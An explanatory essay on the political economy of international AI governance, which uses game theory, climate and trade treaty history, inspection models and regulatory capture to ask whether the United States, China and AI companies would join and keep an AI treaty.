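# The political economy of AI governance: why global rules must fit the incentives of those who must comply

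## The claim and the background it needs

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules are national, but AI systems and their effects cross borders, so researchers and campaigners have also proposed global rules, including treaties to limit the most capable systems. Political economy is the study of how the interests and power of governments, firms and officials shape which rules governments make and keep. A political economist assessing a proposed AI treaty asks whether the states and companies concerned would gain by joining and obeying it.

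Jack Stennett's *Local detours on a narrow path* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, says that a global framework for AI "needs to be coherent with political economy incentives". Stennett was examining how A Narrow Path, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would fare in China. According to the post, checking proposals against these incentives helps people judge what is realistic, saves effort on proposals that nobody could enforce, and lets treaty designers prepare for foreseeable failures.

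These uses need different amounts of evidence. A drafter needs only a plausible account of how a failure might happen to design around it, but anyone who wants to drop a proposal has to show that it would fail and that no amendment would fix it. Stennett mostly argues for redesign, calls the idea that effective governance with China is impossible "likely wrong", and warns that claiming it is impossible could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

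An incentive here is any expected gain or loss that affects a choice. Governments care about money, but also about military security, prestige and staying in power, and officials care about their careers. If we count whatever moved a government to act as its incentive, the claim that rules must fit incentives fits any outcome and so predicts nothing. Testing the claim requires identifying a government's interests beforehand and then checking whether it behaved accordingly. Incentives also may not explain all compliance, since governments sometimes keep treaties out of legal habit or conviction.

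### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Companies working alone produced 87 notable models that year, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

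"Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the count comes from a hand-picked list. The American lead is clearer at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that American developers made every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 through 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Training and running these systems takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. Chips from the American company Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Any limit on chips would therefore depend heavily on TSMC, but Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

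Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes China's total hard to estimate. Through 2025, smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. A treaty that capped each country's compute would therefore start from an uncertain baseline.

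Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are another party to any rule. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a combined 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the big cloud services host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company based in one country may also build its data centres in another. A rule on frontier models could therefore involve a developer, a separate owner of the chips, and two or more governments.

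Because of this concentration, a treaty would need few signatures to cover most of the frontier, but any one of those parties could wreck it by refusing to sign. Governments would also be making promises about machines and research that they do not run. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says private corporations, more than states, increasingly control advanced computing power, frontier models and the direction of research.

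### Why a treaty has no outside enforcer

When one company breaks a contract with another, a court can order it to pay and have its assets seized if it refuses. No authority has comparable power over states. A treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, and many treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, can each veto sanctions against themselves.

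Governments have left major security treaties when their priorities changed. Stennett cites Russia's withdrawal from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, once such defences had become a higher priority. Leaving a treaty is different from cheating on it. Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement and stay in it, while compliance is doing what the agreement requires. Without an outside enforcer, both depend on what the parties want and what they can do to one another. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to join and obey it without being compelled.

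Free-riding makes such agreements hard to reach. A free-rider enjoys the benefits of others' restraint without restraining itself, which is possible here because a lower risk of a global AI accident protects countries outside the treaty as well as those inside it. Suppose that ten states could each hold back on dangerous AI development, and that each state that does so gives up 3 units of benefit but makes all ten states safer by 1 unit apiece. If all ten hold back, each receives 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. A state that drops out while the other nine continue receives 9 and gives up nothing. Every state has the same incentive to drop out, and if they all do, each ends with zero.

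### The prisoners' dilemma

The two-player version of this problem is the prisoners' dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In an AI version, the United States and China each choose whether to restrain frontier development or to race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

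| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Signing a treaty does not by itself change any number in the table, so each government still does better by breaking its promise to restrain.

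The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, though its companies and officials may want different things. It lets each country choose only once, but governments deal with each other for decades and can respond to a betrayal later. It also assumes a particular ranking of outcomes, and much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which numbers belong in the table. A government that saw a serious chance of losing control of its own AI, for example, might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then do best to show restraint if the other side did, and its main worry would be whether the other side could be trusted.

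### Three different objections to a treaty

Arguments against an AI treaty often mix three claims that need different evidence. One is that the treaty is undesirable, meaning that the world, or a particular country, would be worse off even if everybody obeyed it. That judgement depends on how dangerous frontier AI is and what people would lose by slowing it down, so facts about who would comply do not settle it. A government that believes this about its own country prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, which swaps the 3s and 2s in the table. Game theorists call the result deadlock. Both sides race and both prefer that outcome, so a treaty offers them no shared gain.

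President Trump's position in November 2026 looks like an objection of this sort. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese leaders took opposite public positions. But public positions are weak evidence of what a government privately prefers. A country that is ahead may reject global rules because it thinks they are harmful or because it expects better terms later, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to call for cooperation.

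A separate claim is that states will not sign a treaty. States may refuse even a treaty that would leave them all better off, because of free-riding, pressure from companies at home, or a dispute over who gives up more. Stennett suggests that the United States, as the current leader, might see little reason to sign an agreement that lets China catch up. The claim also depends on the treaty, since governments that reject a cap on their best systems may still accept a communication channel. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The article mentions no limit on frontier development.

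The remaining claim is that states will sign agreements and then break them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a promise is easy to make, and a foreign government would struggle to see whether an army was keeping it.

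The remedies differ as well. Better inspection can deter cheating, but it won't persuade a government to join a treaty it thinks is harmful. Money or access to chips might persuade a reluctant state to sign but leave it just as tempted to cheat afterwards. The claims are still connected, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a good reason not to sign, and a way to catch cheating could change its decision.

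### A weak and a strong reading

On a weak reading of Stennett's sentence, incentives are one constraint on treaty design, alongside what is technically possible and what national law allows. If a rule gives some party a reason to cheat, the drafter should change the rule or offset the temptation. Stennett reads the claim this way and recommends combining penalties for defection with rewards such as access to advanced chips.

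On a strong reading of the claim, present incentives determine which global rules are possible. Chatham House comes close to this view when it calls binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance "close to impossible" under the present political economy, because countries pursuing growth will not tolerate regulatory friction and geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to keep limits on military capabilities. But it allows for limited coordination in narrow domains and expects that a serious AI crisis could make governments accept what they now refuse, so it leaves open how long the present situation will last.

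The obvious objection to the strong reading is that a treaty can change the payoffs. If racing brought an expected penalty of more than 1 unit, the 4 in the table would fall below 3 and the 2 would fall below 1. Each state would then do better by restraining, whatever the other did. A defender of the strong reading can answer that the same governments would have to agree to the penalty in advance and then impose it at some loss to themselves, so they would face a similar incentive problem over the penalty itself. Whether they could overcome it depends on how governments behave, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

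The weak reading would lose most of its value if the success or failure of treaties had little to do with their members' interests. The strong reading would fail if governments had joined and kept agreements that went against the interests they had beforehand, or if well-chosen terms had made reluctant states willing. The following sections test both readings against earlier treaties, the conduct of AI companies, the positions of the United States and China, and the practical costs of inspection and enforcement.

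## What makes a state join a treaty and keep to it

The economist Scott Barrett studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce, mostly environmental ones. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation and give its members reason to comply, while still demanding a substantial change in their behaviour. The same reasoning applies to AI wherever states can free-ride on one another's restraint.

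It is easy to design a treaty that achieves any two of wide participation, full compliance and deep commitments. If drafters ask for very little, nearly every country will sign and comply. In 2008 only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were outside the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and every member complied with it because it did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. Drafters can also collect ambitious promises if they don't worry about compliance. After a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, and none of them did. If drafters settle for a few committed members, those members may make deep cuts, but polluting industries can then move to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage.

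It is hard for a treaty to combine wide participation, compliance and strong obligations, because a fix for one tends to damage another. Tougher obligations make it more tempting to stay out or cheat, so the treaty needs a larger penalty. But punishing another state usually also hurts the state that does it, so governments are less likely to believe that a large penalty will be imposed than a small one. States that do believe it will bargain for weaker obligations. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. The concession kept both countries in the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

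A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works. The political scientist David Victor found that countries nearly always comply with environmental treaties, although few have working means of enforcement. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, attributes this mainly to shallow commitments. A 1985 European agreement, for example, required its members to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below 1980 levels within eight years. Several had complied almost as soon as they signed, since they were already regulating sulphur to clean up city air. Such cases don't show whether governments obey treaties out of legal habit or self-interest, because obeying required so little change. The American and Chinese promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI would be another such case if both armies already intended to do so.

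### How much a self-enforcing treaty can achieve

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two mathematical models to estimate how much a treaty can achieve without an enforcer. In both models, when many countries share a problem, a treaty can achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately. Barrett worked through versions of both models in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

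One example has ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total pollution that all ten cut, q is the country's own cut, and w and c set the size of the benefits and costs. Barrett set w at 10 and c at 0.25. A country acting alone cuts pollution until one more unit would cost it more than it would gain, which happens at 40 units. Treaty members also count one another's gains, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members. Outsiders still cut 40. The table shows some of the results in the FAO report.

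| Members | Each member cuts | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Suppose two countries have signed a treaty. A third earns 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops growing at three members. With three members, the treaty raises the world's total earnings by 19,200, about 12% of the 162,000 that full cooperation would add. A treaty of all ten countries would not last, because the first to leave would increase its earnings from 20,000 to 32,600.

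The limit of three comes from this formula. With other formulas, Barrett got treaties with anywhere from no members to every country, but large treaties survived only where full cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway. Members can punish a departure only by cutting their own pollution less. In a large treaty, one departure makes little difference to the others, so they have little reason to respond strongly, and the country that left loses little.

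In this example, as in the prisoners' dilemma, each country decides only once. In Barrett's other model, the same countries face the decision repeatedly. In the standard theory of repeated games, any number of countries can cooperate if they care enough about the future and threaten to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats. Barrett objects that after a violation everyone, including the victims, would gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again. The cheat knows this, so the threat is not credible. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the victims would rather carry out than renegotiate.

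Treaties with many members again offered small gains. In one set of examples in the FAO report, Barrett lowered the assumed cost of cutting pollution, and the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation rose from 67 to 102. But the gain from cooperating fell by more than half, because countries would now cut more pollution without a treaty. Barrett later proved more generally, in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to 200 or more.

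In the models, cooperation is more likely to succeed in small groups. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) signed a treaty to protect the North Pacific fur seal, which hunters had nearly wiped out. It banned hunting at sea and gave Japan and Canada a share of the seals that the United States and Russia took on land. If the parties could not agree on how to remedy a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty by giving notice. All four would have been worse off without the treaty, so each had a strong reason to comply. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of the same report, counts the treaty as a success.

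An AI treaty could also start with just the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) distinguishes "narrow but deep" treaties from "broad but shallow" ones. He prefers the broad kind for climate change, because sharing the work among more countries lowers its total cost. The concentration of frontier AI favours a narrow treaty, at least at first. But limiting a treaty to two parties does not make cheating less tempting, and a secret lead in AI could be very valuable to a government. Barrett also warns that his conclusions come from special models and might not hold if those models were changed.

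### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by an average of about 5% from a base year, usually 1990, over the period 2008 to 2012. Barrett, writing as that period began, judged that the treaty met none of the three requirements.

The United States negotiated an emissions target 7% below its base-year level under the Kyoto Protocol but stayed out, partly because it feared that emissions would shift to countries without limits (leakage). Its emissions in 2005 were 16.3% above the base year. China, India and other developing countries joined, but the treaty put no limit on their emissions. Russia and Ukraine accepted limits equal to their base-year emissions, although industrial restructuring had already cut their emissions far below that level. In 2005 Russia's emissions were 28.7% below its limit and Ukraine's were 54.7% below. They could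 sell the unused allowance, which critics called "hot air", to countries over their limits.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with an emissions target of 6% below its base year. In 2005 its emissions were 25.3% above the base year, a gap of 31.3 percentage points from the target, and the gap was wider with forests and land use included. The government that ratified the treaty had not adopted the policies needed to meet the target, and its successor gave up on meeting it.

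The penalty gave Canada little reason to change course. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a looser one to offset the penalty. It could also miss the target again. The other members could suspend a violator's right to trade allowances, but they might well refuse, because the suspension would move the market price and hurt some of the countries that had complied.

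The United Nations (2011) recorded Canada's notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, and Canada left a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. Environment minister Peter Kent put the cost of meeting Canada's obligations at $13.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). He also argued that the treaty "will not work" because it did not require cuts from the United States or China, as IISD (2011), an environmental policy institute, reported. Both reasons fit the free-rider problem, since Canada would have paid for its cuts while the two largest emitters were not required to make any.

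The countries that stayed in Kyoto complied better than Barrett had feared. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the final emissions data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than their limits, and all nine complied by using the treaty's trading and credit schemes. Together the members beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but hot air accounted for about 2.2 billion of that. American and Canadian participation would have reduced the surplus by roughly another billion. If the two effects add up, Kyoto would have missed its combined target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year with both countries in it and no hot air. The final figures therefore support the complaint that Kyoto demanded too little of its members.

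### The steel tariffs

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can punish each other through trade. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of 8% to 30% on imported steel. The European Union filed a complaint within days, according to the European Commission's record, and seven other WTO members joined it. A WTO panel ruled against the United States, and in November 2003 the appeals body upheld the ruling. The EU could then put tariffs on American goods, up to the value of the trade it had lost. It chose products from states that mattered in the coming presidential election, including citrus fruit from Florida.

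Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, 11 days before the EU was due to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports (Patterson 2003, *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*). The White House denied any connection and cited changed economic circumstances. Many people doubted this because the official review the White House relied on had come out in September. The timing supports Barrett's view that the threat worked, though the tariffs were also raising costs for American steel users, which may have contributed to the decision.

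The threat was believable because the EU could act without US consent, and the harm would fall mainly on American exporters. Barrett says this differs from Kyoto because trade is an exchange in which each party can withhold something from the other, whereas nobody can withhold climate protection from a free-rider. An AI treaty could resemble either a trade agreement or a climate agreement. If it aimed to prevent a global accident, a violation would harm many states slightly, and perhaps none of them enough to retaliate. If it limited a race between the United States and China, each would have a direct reason to respond to the other's cheating.

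The WTO process was slow, however. The United States kept its tariffs for about 21 months without penalty, and Barrett suspects this delay is why breaking the rules was worthwhile. A similar delay would matter much more under an AI treaty if a violator could gain a decisive lead in a few months.

The WTO's system has also broken down since then. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States refused to approve new members, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. The United States said it would appeal the rulings against its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, according to the legal briefing *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* (2023). Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th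 Time* reports that the United States has continued to block new members. By December 2026 steel tariffs had reached 50% and a trade deal between the EU and the United States was under strain, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). The WTO's most powerful member disabled an enforcement system it had accepted for years. An AI treaty that relied on a court or a sanctions committee would face the same risk if the United States or China could block appointments or decisions.

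### Two conditions for a treaty that holds

A state weighs a treaty twice, once when it decides whether to join and again whenever it has a chance to cheat. Consider a deal between two states that needs both of them. From one state's point of view:

- R is its payoff without a deal.
- C is its payoff if both states comply.
- T is its payoff if it cheats and nobody finds out.
- F is the penalty for a state that inspectors find guilty.
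- p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat.
- q is the chance that inspectors wrongly find an honest state guilty.
- k is what the state pays for inspection.

Suppose that the other state complies, and that any finding of guilt ends the deal and brings the penalty. An honest state gets C if inspectors correctly clear it, and R − F if they make a mistake. Its average payoff before paying for inspection is

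H = (1 − q)C + q(R − F).

A cheat gets T if it escapes and R − F if inspectors catch it, an average of (1 − p)T + p(R − F). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when H is no smaller than this. Rearranging gives the complying condition:

p ≥ (T − H) / (T − R + F).

The cost k does not appear here, because the state pays for inspection whether it is honest or not. It does affect the decision to join. An honest state gains from the deal only if what remains after paying for inspection is at least what it would have had anyway, so the joining condition is

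H − k ≥ R.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same payoffs C, T and R to a pause in AI development between two rival powers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose T is 10, C is 6, R is 2, and inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time.

| Penalty (F) | False findings (q) | Honest payoff (H) | Detection needed (p) | Most a state will pay for inspection |
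|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.6 | 55% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 10% | 4.8 | 32.5% | 2.8 |
| 36 | 10% | 2.0 | about 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 0% | 6.0 | 25% | 4.0 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 cuts the detection needed from 55% to 32.5%, because a cheat has more to lose. But an honest state might suffer the same penalty by mistake, so the most it will pay for inspection drops from 3.6 to 2.8. At a penalty of 36, it would pay nothing. However large the penalty, the chance of catching a cheat must also stay above the chance of accusing an honest state, or the penalty deters honesty as much as cheating. Reducing false findings helps meet both conditions, as the last row shows. A treaty designer with money to spend on inspection should therefore try to reduce false findings as well as catch more violations.

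In practice, p has to mean the chance that inspectors catch a cheat and the other parties then act. Everyone could see that Canada was far above its Kyoto target, but no effective penalty followed and the treaty carried on without Canada, so p was in effect close to zero.

AI raises the opposite difficulty, because a violation may be hard to see. Barrett argued that a treaty able to deter states from staying out would get compliance "free-of-charge". The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a punishment that keeps states in should also deter cheating. That follows only if the other parties can see the cheating. A state that refuses to join an AI treaty does so openly, but one that joins might train a forbidden system in secret. Using the invented numbers, and assuming no penalty and a 20% chance of detection, a state that cheated would average 8.4, against 5.6 if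 it complied and 2 without a deal. It would therefore gain most by signing the treaty and then breaking it.

The complying condition also depends on how much a government expects to gain from cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose. If so, rational states would not want to cheat as long as they had some confidence that others were holding back, and a treaty would need little enforcement. In the example, if T fell from 10 to 5 while the penalty was zero, complying would be the better choice even without inspectors. Barrett allows for a similar exception in climate policy: if crossing some threshold meant certain catastrophe for every country, as an asteroid strike might, each would do its part to avoid it without being forced. The exception applies to AI only if governments are convinced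 of the danger. A government that thinks it can probably control a superintelligent system still has a high T and will act on that belief, even if it is wrong.

### When the others can go ahead alone

The joining condition above compares membership with R, because one refusal ends a two-party deal. In a larger treaty the others may go ahead, and a state that stays out can then free-ride. Call its payoff in that position W. The joining condition becomes

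H − k ≥ W.

Suppose W is 5 in the invented example, and a finding of guilt still ends the deal for everyone. With no penalty, a state would pay at most 0.6 for inspection, down from 3.6. With a penalty of 8, honest membership is worth only 4.8, so the state would stay out even if inspection cost nothing. A penalty that two parties would accept can therefore keep states out of a larger treaty.

Cheating also becomes more tempting if the other members keep the treaty going after catching a violator. The violator then falls back to W instead of R, and without a penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 55% to 82%. The members could threaten to end the treaty, as the parties to the fur seal treaty could. But the more they gain from the treaty, the less likely they are to give it up to punish one state.

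For the United States and China, R is probably the better guide, since neither is likely to restrain itself for long if the other refuses. A smaller country with its own AI developers, such as South Korea, might reasonably expect the two to go ahead without it. It could then free-ride, and might attract developers who wanted to escape the treaty's limits. Members could bring such a country in by paying it to join, which raises H, or by denying outsiders something they want, which lowers W. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both methods.

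## How AI companies shape the rules governments will accept

In the treaty models, each government has one payoff from joining and another from staying out. In practice, officials have to estimate those payoffs, and AI companies influence the estimates. If the United States slowed frontier development, much of its loss would be revenue for companies such as Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which also provide much of what officials know about the technology. A company's interest can therefore become part of a state's position without anyone breaking a law.

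### From a company's interest to a state's position

Lobbying is the most visible way AI companies influence the rules. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years and reached $175 million in 2025, according to Chatham House. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, the main European law on AI, which is more than the industry would spend on lobbying in six years at the 2025 rate. The industry's lobbyists also work on many laws besides the AI Act.

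Regulators are much further behind in research. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. By October, figures in Fortune for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone added up to as much as $740 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, started with £100 million for two years. Most agencies cannot test a frontier model on their own, so they rely on what developers report or on the access they choose to give.

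Even an honest regulator can come to share the industry's view, because the industry supplies most of the evidence. Hadfield and Clark call regulators' lack of expertise a "technical deficit". They warn that governments that leave technical standards to industry also hand over value judgements that elected bodies should make. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Hadfield and Clark propose making AI companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses, though a company would then have a reason to pick a lenient one.

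Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Delaying a product is less drastic than leaving, and Meta and Apple have both done so with AI releases in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Leaving the United States would be harder, because most of the world's new AI compute is there and the US government can restrict chip exports to other countries. The threat therefore works best against countries that buy frontier AI from abroad.

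Companies don't need to threaten some governments, because those governments already want their investment. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on earlier work in political economy to argue that states often gain more power by relying on large companies than by constraining them. According to Chatham House, Britain's government promised AI regulation but then focused on attracting American investment.

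### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is now usually called regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms or officials it should be overseeing. Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter about Stigler's article that it never used the phrase.

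The theory depends on how widely gains and losses are spread. Stigler put the cost of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more, or roughly $25 for each American. That was too little to make most people campaign against the quotas, while a few oil companies each gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this point to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Limits on frontier AI would follow a similar pattern. A handful of developers would bear most of the cost, while the people protected would live all over the world, and most of them could not vote in the country that set the limits.

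Stigler listed four things that industries want from a government: money, barriers to new competitors, action against rival products or in favour of complementary ones, and fixed prices. He expected established firms to prefer barriers over money, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. The American aviation regulator, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Requiring a licence to train frontier models could also keep out newcomers if only existing developers could afford to qualify.

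To test the theory, Stigler compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, and also where railway journeys were longer, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. These two measures and the quality of the roads explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern only partly supports the theory, because protecting weak roads from heavy trucks also serves the public interest.

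The largest firms do not always get the most from politics. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. A later essay in ProMarket rejects Stigler's general rule altogether, on the ground that regulators nearly always care whether a regulation will have good consequences. It recommends studying what information regulators receive and why they believe it.

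A rule can also serve the public while favouring large firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2022), gives the example of American drug regulation. Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective protects patients, but large companies can afford the tests much more easily than small ones. An AI rule that helps the companies that asked for it may likewise still be a good rule.

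### When rules differ between countries

Stigler described industries that deal with one government, whereas Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold study AI companies that deal with many. They model regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and if it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade the rules. The government can then enforce the rules more strictly or tolerate the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. Each side considers the other's likely response, so a government may write a weaker rule because companies might leave.

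When rules differ between countries, companies can move activities to wherever the rules suit them best, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. These differences can also cost companies money, because they may have to build a separate product for each market. Lancieri and colleagues argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that governments and companies have to trade these problems off against each other. The trade-off may produce common rules among groups of countries with similar interests.

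Rules can converge without a treaty. Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, an example of the "Brussels effect". But Lancieri and colleagues thought this unlikely for AI, at least in the short to medium term. They expected countries to keep separate rules where security or industrial policy mattered most and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They worried most that companies would persuade every government to accept the same weak rules.

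On this account, strict national laws can make companies more willing to support a treaty. A developer that faces five demanding and incompatible laws would save money under a single global standard, but one that faces a strict law in Europe and very little regulation elsewhere would do better to keep its freedom outside Europe. Light regulation in the United States therefore weakens one commercial reason its companies might have for wanting a treaty.

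Lancieri and colleagues also say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, which leads enforcement of EU privacy law against the many companies with European headquarters there. The regulator's record is more mixed. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, but only after regulators from other EU countries overruled its plan to impose no fine. The case suggests that a treaty should not leave enforcement entirely to the country where a company is based.

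### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said little about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added binding duties for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, as TIME reported in 2023. France and Germany then pressed to weaken the foundation-model rules because they feared for European competitiveness. In November 2023, the two countries and Italy proposed replacing binding rules with codes of conduct.

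France's position was close to that of Mistral, a French developer whose advisers included Cédric O, a former digital minister. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as partial capture. But the French government had its own reasons to want a strong national AI company, so their agreement does not show who persuaded whom. In February 2024, about two months after negotiators settled the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The partnership weakened the argument that softer rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

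The campaign only partly succeeded. The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold, its developer must normally also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow it, according to Chatham House.

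Pressure on the law continued after it passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on time in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies and the governments that shared their concerns changed the EU's rules considerably, but they did not stop the EU from regulating frontier models.

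### Nvidia and chip sales to China

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that many of them could buy. Nvidia attacked the rule. Within four months the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would withdraw it, calling it a burden on industry and harmful to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

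Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials had never defined the harm that the controls should prevent. Nobody therefore had to show that the harm had become less likely before relaxing the controls, and the debate became a negotiation over business interests. The sequence suited Nvidia, but that does not prove Nvidia caused it. A new president had taken office, and some officials believed that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. The revenue share also gives the US government a financial interest in the sales.

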